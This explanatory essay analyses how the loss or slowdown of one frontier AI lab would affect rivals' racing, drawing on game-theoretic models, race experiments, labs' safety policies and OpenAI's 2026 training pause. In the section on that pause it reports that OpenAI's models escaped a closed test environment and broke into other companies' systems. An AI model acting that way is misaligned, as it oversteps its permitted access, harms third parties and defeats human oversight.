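| Case | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95 percent | 14.6 months | 81 percent |
| Three labs racing | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Two labs racing | 11 percent | 27.7 months | 53 percent |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
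| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The other rows follow from those choices, and Gan presents all the rows as an illustrative scenario.

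In the model, when one of three labs drops out, the other two cut research from 50 to 11 percent and take almost ten months longer. Each was hurrying partly to beat two rivals, and now there is only one. Each also has a better chance of winning, and so more to lose in a catastrophe.

Those reasons account for little of the ten months. A survivor's gain from finishing a month sooner falls only from 2.75 to 2.5 percent. Most of the slowdown comes from Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard, at any given research share, is the same however many labs there are. When one of three labs closes, each survivor's share of that hazard rises from a third to half. The model thus treats the same lab doing the same experiments as 50 percent more dangerous, which gives its owners that much more reason for care. Gan adopts the assumption to isolate the effect of market structure, and it suits a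 comparison between two industries but not a case in which a court closes one lab in an existing industry.

A better guide is Gan's case in which one lab slows drastically but all three remain, so each lab's part in the danger stays at a third. The lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the level it would have under a common rule. Its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab itself, since under Gan's formula the chance would still have fallen to about 61 percent if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent.

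The effect on the finish date is even smaller. Gan assumes that a lab needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast, and that total compute doubles every six months, so a lab that holds back at first has more compute later. Halving the share of compute used for research from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish only from 18 to 22.1 months. By the same formula, if one of three labs practically stopped and the others responded by dropping to 35 percent, those two would finish after about 20 months, a delay of about two months.

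### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Gan also works out the hurdle when each lab carries a fixed hazard of its own, whatever the number of labs. With the hazard weight set at one third, the condition becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)

Going from three labs to two now lowers the hurdle only from 8.3 to 7.5 percent a month. Interpolating between the values of *V* that Gan reports suggests that the two remaining labs would spend about 35 percent of their compute on research and finish in about 20 months, much as they would if the third lab only slowed down. Applying both versions of the hurdle to larger races shows how much the results depend on which version is used.

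| Number of labs | Hurdle if total hazard is fixed | Hurdle if hazard per lab is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 percent | 7.5 percent |
| 3 | 8.3 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 4 | 10.6 percent | 8.0 percent |
| 5 | 12.5 percent | 7.5 percent |

If each lab poses a fixed hazard, the hurdle is highest with three labs. Going from five labs to four, or from four to three, would therefore make the remaining labs race slightly harder. The chance of catastrophe would still fall because there would be one fewer source of danger, but the frontier would advance a little sooner.

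Rivals can also speed up when a lab slows slightly but stays in the race. A rival's odds of winning the prize improve, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason for care. But it is also closer to an even contest with whoever remains, which gives it a reason to speed up, because a month's head start shifts the odds most when the contest is even. Gan shows that, near a level race among N labs, rivals slow down if the winner's prize (Π) is worth more than N(N − 2) times what every surviving lab gets anyway (B), and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. The threshold rises to 3 with three labs, 8 with four and 15 with five.

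Gan's baseline, with three labs and Π/B of 3, is exactly at the threshold, so if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals don't respond. If it slows down more, they slow down too. When the lab cuts its research to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 percent, and when it cuts to 5 percent, they cut to 44 percent.

The level of danger matters as much as the number of labs. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, a month of delay is worth only 1.7 percent at the racing share. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes, because impatience and disregard for others' losses already push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates also cover futures without a full-speed takeoff, so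 Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher, but nobody knows by how much. If safety knowledge did not improve with time, no lab in the model would slow down.

A change in the prize would have a larger effect than the loss of a competitor. If Π fell from three times *B* to equal *B*, with κ unchanged, three racing labs would cut research to 8.4 percent and finish after about 29 months. A legal ruling that made leadership less profitable for every lab might have this effect, although Gan does not consider one. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of a common rule if they all published every discovery immediately, since none could then get ahead. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in the model, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

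### When danger itself holds companies back

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and never revise it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or public preparedness, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is past the threshold, both firms face a risk at each moment of losing all future profits. That risk rises or stays the same as the firm moves further past the threshold. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's progress.

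A firm that races instead of keeping to the threshold gains ground at speed 1 − *g*. If both race, the extra ground is worth (1 − *g*)(α − β) to each. If the rival will race regardless, a firm deciding whether to join weighs the hazard against (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard. The two amounts divide the possible values of the effective hazard into three regions.

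When the effective hazard is below the smaller amount, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the kind studied has both firms keeping to the threshold forever. Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do. Above the larger amount, pacing is still an equilibrium but perpetual racing is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1.

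Even in the middle region, where both firms would prefer to pace, neither can make that happen just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the rival always races, the leader's payoff is 0.345 if it races and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, because slowing down gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. If the rival is ready to pace once it has caught up, the payoff from slowing down is about 0.370, so the leader slows down.

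A setback to one of two level firms puts the other ahead, so the relevant part of the pacing equilibrium is how the firms behave once one leads. The firm behind always races to catch up. The leader may keep racing, race for a while and then pause, or hold to the safety threshold until its rival draws level. The table applies these rules to two firms that are level at the threshold and shows how a setback to one would affect the other. These results are inferences that Fudenberg and Koh do not draw, and the last column also assumes that the hazard is constant beyond the threshold.

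| Effective hazard | If the rival is delayed | If the rival is gone for good |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The other firm goes on racing | The survivor races |
| Middle, firms racing | The other firm goes on racing | The survivor races |
| Middle, firms pacing | The other firm waits if the gap is small and races if it is large | The survivor starts to race |
| High | The other firm keeps to the threshold | The survivor keeps to the threshold |

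The setback doesn't slow the remaining firm in any of these cases. If both firms were racing, the remaining firm was already at top speed and stays there. If the setback hits a firm that was ahead, it causes only a delay as long as that firm's lead.

In the middle region, if one of two firms that have both been holding back gets into trouble, the other may start racing. With the numbers from the example, waiting for a delayed rival is better than racing on permanently only if the gap is less than about 0.29, the distance a firm covers at full speed in 0.29 units of time. A short suspension might therefore leave the restraint intact, but a long one would lead the other firm to race. A rival's permanent exit would have the same effect, because the remaining firm no longer has to subtract β for the rival's progress, which makes racing the better choice until the hazard reaches the higher boundary.

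*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), points the other way. It assumes that both firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and that stopping is permanent. If one firm stops, the other continues alone until further progress no longer justifies the risk. In one example, the firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with technology. With typical values from that example, two active firms both stop after about 3.5 units of progress. If one drops out at 2, the other stops at about 2.8, and if one drops out at 1, the other stops at about 2.3. The survivor still advances at full speed, so losing a rival lowers the final level of the technology without delaying any advance up to that level.

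The models disagree because they make different assumptions about how a close rival affects the value of further progress. In *Racing to Ruin* and in most of Gan's cases, a firm with a close rival can gain a lot by pulling ahead, while a firm already far in front gains little from extending its lead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each step forward raises profit by the same percentage wherever the rival is. The first assumption better describes an AI lab whose customers compare its model with the next-best one every few weeks. The second better describes a lab that earns money mainly by doing work that no AI could do before, and such a lab would have no reason to slow down if a competitor closed.

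Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that danger restrains racers at all. In Tan's model, the first of two players to deploy AGI takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both equally. A player who expects the other to deploy faces the same catastrophe whether or not it waits, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different answer because a firm in their model can sometimes get its rival to pause by pausing first. If one of Tan's two players dropped out, the other would again have a reason to wait, because waiting could avoid the catastrophe. If one of five players dropped out, the remaining four would be in the same position as before.

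The effect of information also depends on whether firms can respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues found it safest for teams to know nothing about one another, but in their model teams choose only once. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden or firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, because they can't respond to changes they don't know about. A court order is public, so rivals would learn of it sooner than of a quiet decision to slow down.

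### When the leader stops

None of these models allows for one lab learning from another's work, except in Gan's case of complete publication. If the runner-up has been borrowing the leader's ideas, it will slow down as it catches up with a leader that has stopped, because there is less and less left to borrow. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out for two countries. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by closing a fixed fraction of the gap each month. Let *u* be the ratio of borrowed progress to its own when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research continues at constant speed, then

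catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

When *u* is close to zero, a three-month lead takes three months to close. When the follower borrows half its progress from the leader, *u* is 1 and the same lead takes 4.2 months to close. When the follower borrows four fifths, the lead takes six months. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the follower starts six months behind, borrows 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario, not from measurements, and calculated the share of borrowing that would make them consistent.

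Progress after the delay could slow much more than the delay itself suggests. In Gan's model, the follower has nobody to learn from once it is in front, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the speed the leader would have managed at the same date and capability. If AI companies behaved the same way, losing the leader would be far worse than a delay equal to its lead. But several American labs do original research at the frontier, so each could borrow from the others most of what it borrows from the leader.

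### What the models leave out

All these models fix the number of competitors in advance, so no newcomer can replace a lab that shuts down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can push some firms to deploy AI too early, while others wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A lab's exit could therefore make room for a waiting firm to deploy, or remove the early deployer it was waiting to learn from.

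A more serious gap is how Gan's model of racing labs treats compute. Each lab has its own supply, which grows at the same rate whatever happens to the others, and serving customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff. In the model, only fear of catastrophe keeps a lab from moving its customers' compute into research. Real labs are limited by chips and money, so survivors could speed up by taking over the closed lab's chips and funding. If the two survivors in Gan's example split the third lab's compute, each would have 1.5 times as much as before. Spending 35 percent of that on research would use slightly more compute than spending 50 percent of the original amount, so the two-month delay would disappear.

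Revenue during the race could speed up or slow down a surviving lab. A survivor that gained the closed lab's customers could buy more compute, as in the revenue loop. But it would have to use some of that compute to serve them, and with one fewer competitor it might keep their business without improving its models so quickly. In Gan's model, labs receive their payoff only at the end of the race, so the model can't show which of these effects is larger. It also assumes that companies make the calculations its equations require, an assumption that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests with human players.

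Gan's estimate of how two surviving labs would behave leaves out foreign competitors. If an American lab closed and the other American labs treated Chinese developers as full rivals, the race would shrink from, say, five competitors to four instead of from three to two. With a fixed hazard per lab, the hurdle would then rise from 7.5 to 8.0 percent a month, and the survivors would speed up slightly.

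## Do AI companies respond to one another as the models assume?

The formal models of races assume that each competitor watches the others, weighs the danger and sets its speed accordingly. AI companies rarely explain why they sped up or slowed down, so the most controlled evidence on whether competitors behave this way comes from people playing a game.

### People racing in pairs

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people raced in pairs, each representing a company, and analyses the choices of 338 of them. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe development moves it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last,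 so a race lasts nine rounds on average.

Unsafe development also earns a player more points in every round, whatever the other player does. The table gives the points per round that *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists for a later repetition of the game.

| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

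Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it. But a winner may then lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent that is fixed for each race. A player who finishes behind always keeps their points.

These rules give almost all the points to a player with even a tiny lead. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60 percent. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead with 110.4 points and a 6.7 percent chance of losing them, for an average of about 103. The other player gets less than 9. Raising the maximum risk to 90 percent lowers the leader's average only to 99.

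Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but the data did not support it. People facing a 90 percent maximum chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60 percent. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that a single Unsafe move is an excellent bet at either level. The researchers also measured each player's general appetite for risk separately, but could not use it to predict Unsafe choices.

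Of the other patterns, imitation was the most reliable. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out how the player opened the game. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates imply that being ahead did not make them more cautious.

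If AI companies behaved like these players, a setback to one lab would mainly lead its rivals to ease off by giving them a slower competitor to imitate. A rival that was already rushing would not slow down merely because it had taken the lead. The lab that suffered the setback might take more risks once it could resume.

The game leaves out the shared danger that is central to most of the formal models. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, one lab's catastrophe ruins everyone, whereas a player in the experiment can lose only through their own Unsafe choices. The findings therefore provide evidence about how people respond to competition, but hardly any about whether a shared danger would restrain them.

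The experimental results also cast some doubt on the idea that racers calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which strategies spread when they pay well. When payoffs had a strong influence, the most successful strategy depended on the maximum risk. At 10 percent, it was to always choose Unsafe; at 60 percent, to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent; and at 90 percent, to open with Safe and then copy. The simulation matched the human choices best when payoffs had very little influence and much of the behaviour was random. A company may calculate better than a volunteer in an experiment, but Nash equilibrium is a demanding standard for either.

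### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues, whose team includes Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game in August 2026 with seven language models as players. They first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions on topics such as the rules, the payoffs and the state of play. A model could recite the rules correctly and still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Some models played differently when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or changed the labels for the two choices, although the game was the same.

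People varied more in how they played than the models, which tended towards extreme policies. Two models that chose Unsafe equally often could still respond quite differently to the level of risk, to the opponent's last move and to being behind. Pham and colleagues therefore warn against inferring from a similar average that a model plays as people do.

They also ran races with three, four and five players, which are more relevant to what happens when a competitor leaves. Unsafe choices did not become steadily rarer as the number of players fell, so having fewer rivals did not reliably make the models more cautious. The pattern also differed from model to model. The models sometimes misunderstood the game, which makes these results poor evidence about company executives and is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which language models play the parts of the labs.

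### What the labs' own policies say about rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each put in writing some of the ways they intend to respond to competitors. Under their voluntary policies on catastrophic risks, some of each company's precautions depend on what its competitors do.

Anthropic changed its position most. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." The old pledge was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic could always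 revise the policy and had said it might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, points out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic loosened its commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, as a player in a formal model would.

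An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if it has to.
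- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Broadly, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of research progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has already doubled, which would put the company close to that threshold.

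None of these commitments requires Anthropic to wait when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and since April its policy has stated that it remains free to do so, but both statements leave the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

A serious setback to both OpenAI and Google could leave Anthropic clearly ahead, and the first commitment would then apply. Anthropic would have to slow down until it had made its safety argument or another company caught up. A setback to OpenAI alone would probably not be enough, because Google might still be close. Clear evidence about a rival's next model is also hard to get when labs keep their best models private for months.

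OpenAI added its clause on 15 April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The clause says OpenAI may lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

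Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (17 April 2026) states that some of the company's precautions would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. When Google decides whether a model that could help someone do serious harm is safe enough to release, it may consider what other publicly available models can already do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are equally capable and poorly protected. This test applies to releases, so it does not affect how fast Google develops its next model.

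OpenAI's and Google's clauses concern how careful their rivals are and have little to do with how fast those rivals move. If a reckless competitor shut down, OpenAI and Google would lose one argument for relaxing their own safeguards, but neither clause would give them a reason to change anything if the competitor had been careful.

All three companies judge for themselves whether the conditions hold, and they can rewrite them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. These documents are some evidence of what a lab would do after a rival's collapse, since staff and journalists would notice a breach, but they don't bind a company as a court order does.

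### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

OpenAI soon provided a real case of a leading lab holding itself back. In July 2026, its models got out of a closed test environment and broke into other companies' systems. In response, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and checked the work piece by piece before letting it resume.

A separate problem arose on 7 August, when OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra (first reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards both during the development of a model with critical abilities and before its release. This requirement applies whatever rivals do, and OpenAI did not invoke the framework's clause on competitors to avoid it.

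OpenAI described the slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that other research and work on products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

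The largest run resumed ten days later, on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities available only to selected users.

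Anthropic did not join the slowdown. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Astra, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and delaying others, but that neither was stopping. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had by then publicly called for a way to slow the whole field.

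The lack of response matches Gan's baseline, in which rivals ignore a slight slowdown. But the simpler explanation that they had no time to respond fits equally well. OpenAI gave its full account only after the two weeks had ended, and the largest run had resumed before a competitor could have changed its plans much.

A short pause also leaves a lab's position almost intact. OpenAI's customers kept access to its products, and its chips remained available for other work. The pause may also have helped it keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one. But if a court barred a lab from training for a year, customers and researchers would have time to go elsewhere, and investors would have reason to follow them. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, too, a rival waits during a short delay but keeps racing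 during a long one.

OpenAI also decided for itself which runs to stop and when to restart them. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the pause a positive sign and argued that labs should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. An early restart could therefore mean either that OpenAI had met those standards or that it had grown impatient. Freedman expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts last.

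The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did, because their effect lasts, while the pause delayed some training once. Automated systems now check what OpenAI's models do in higher-risk training and tests, and the company estimates that this takes about 20 percent as much compute as the activity they monitor. If all of its research needed that much extra compute, and if, as Gan assumes, a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, OpenAI's research would run about 9 percent slower, losing about a month every year. The real figure should be lower, because the checks cover only part of the work and should need less compute over time.

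OpenAI wants to extend such requirements. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If that became a common rule, Anthropic and Google would bear similar burdens. Until then, OpenAI bears them alone, though Astra's early sales suggest that the delay did the company little commercial harm.

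### The calls to slow down together

Lab leaders had said for months that no lab could slow down alone. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism for leading developers and governments to slow or pause frontier development together. According to Quartz, it declined to pause alone, arguing that this would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation it wanted. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in different countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

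On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). These would include technical tools and governance arrangements. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause yet (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

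The list of signatories had 1,134 entries on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Even if all the signatories worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would make up less than a seventh of the two companies' combined staff. But as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

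The signatories said no lab could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting. In early September, three days after his company released Astra, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

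When executives claim that a lab cannot slow down alone, they may mean that it would lose too much, or that slowing down would achieve nothing because others would carry on. OpenAI's experience is evidence against the first claim, at least for a pause of a few weeks that affects part of the training. It doesn't test the second, because the pause ended too soon to show whether the frontier would have advanced without OpenAI. The effect of a legal setback depends on the second claim. If Anthropic is right that a pause by one lab changes only who leads, a court order against one lab should also change only who leads.

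Critics reply that the argument is convenient for the companies making it, because a lab can present itself as responsible and keep selling its products while blaming its rivals or governments that fail to act. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that week, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

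Some legislators also reject the idea that the labs must wait for the federal government. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree among themselves immediately on how to pace development. Antitrust law makes this harder than it sounds because it limits what competitors may agree to, but an agreement would be a stronger sign of the labs' sincerity than another appeal to the government.

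A company's argument can be correct even when it serves the company's interests. In Gan's model, labs trapped in a race would prefer a common rule but would still hurry without one. A company that only wanted an excuse to continue would make the same public statements, so its response to a proposed binding rule is better evidence of its motives. Bores's complaint about the audit bills therefore deserves more weight than general suspicion of corporate motives. However, those bills would require audits without limiting speed, so a lab could oppose them and still sincerely want a joint slowdown.

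The federal government has not tested that. In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause, which is the same reasoning the labs apply to one another.

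## How soon would another company reach the same point?

The labs and Bessent both make the familiar argument that if we stop, someone else will do it. For the argument to hold, another company must be able to do the same work and must still want to once its rival has gone. It must also get there soon enough, and behave similarly enough, that the change of company makes no difference. Other companies could take over from any one lab, but the argument is much weaker if they would need two years rather than six weeks.

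### "If we stop, someone else will do it"

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replies to the blogger Scott Alexander's version of the argument, in which efforts to slow AI mostly hold back the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless ones get there first. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which surveys AI experts, thinks people wrongly treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Strong demand doesn't guarantee quick action. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria growing, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

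Fleming had no competitor six weeks behind him, though. Grace's other examples include human cloning and geoengineering, which laws or social disapproval have held back in many countries at once. They are good evidence that a shared rule can slow a technology, but weak evidence about what happens when one company stops.

Grace also questions whether the others would still want to race. In her simplest arms race, building costs a player 1 point, and a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other. Building is always the better choice. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster that costs both players 10 points. A player's average result becomes:

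| | Other player builds | Other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so if one stops for good, the other stops too.

With these payoffs, players copy each other only if the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent. Below 45 percent, a player builds even when the other has stopped. In surveys, the median AI researcher's estimate was 5 to 10 percent, far too low to stop anyone in this game. But Grace made up the payoffs as an illustration, and they make extinction no worse than losing the race. A player who puts the chance at 5 percent stops once the other has stopped if they consider extinction more than 17 times as bad as losing. At 10 percent, extinction only has to be more than eight times as bad. Anthropic's promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead of every competitor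 fits this version of the game.

The replacement argument can also hold for each lab individually without holding for all of them together. Each of five labs could be right that the other four would carry on without it, but if all five stopped, far fewer companies would be able to take over. The argument is therefore not an objection to a common rule that actually binds everyone.

### How far apart the labs are

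Scores on capability indices show how long one lab took to match another. The table's two comparisons between closed labs use Epoch Capabilities Index scores from *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The research group Epoch AI publishes that index. The two comparisons for open-weight models come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a similar index.

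| Later model | Earlier model it matched | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 6 weeks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | About 7 weeks at most |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 9 weeks |
| Ergo (Amazon, open-weight) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 25 weeks |

Anthropic then pulled ahead. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at eight points, or four months. At that rate, Anthropic's five-point lead equals two and a half months of progress. But Anthropic had gained eight points in the ten weeks since Fable 5.1, and at that pace five points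 would take only about six weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. It scored about 62 on a separate index, second to Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It came first on GDPx, a benchmark of specialised work such as chip design and finance, but did badly at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the same weakness. It set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Losing Anthropic would probably set back AI programming more than AI mathematics, and losing OpenAI would probably do the reverse.

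These scores also give a crude estimate of how much one lab adds to the frontier. Without Anthropic's models, the highest Epoch score on 9 November would have been 169 instead of 174. Without OpenAI's, the highest score on 3 September would have been 166 instead of 169, and Anthropic would have made up the difference within about seven weeks. Each lab, while it led, had moved the public frontier forward by roughly one to three months. Gan's equations gave a similar delay of about two months when one of three labs practically stopped.

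The estimate assumes that the other labs would have released the same models on the same dates, even without the missing lab to compete with or learn from. Small differences in score are also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same rounded score, but Bogaart and colleagues give a 72 percent probability that Astra is more capable.

Open-weight models are further behind, but how far depends on the test and the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April.

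The gap can be even larger on tests with secret questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test or accidentally train it on the questions, so the private figure is probably more accurate. So if every closed lab had to stop at once, the best model still available might be most of a year behind.

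### What release dates hide

All these measurements start when a model goes on sale, but a lab may have had the model for months by then. The real lead is

gap between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

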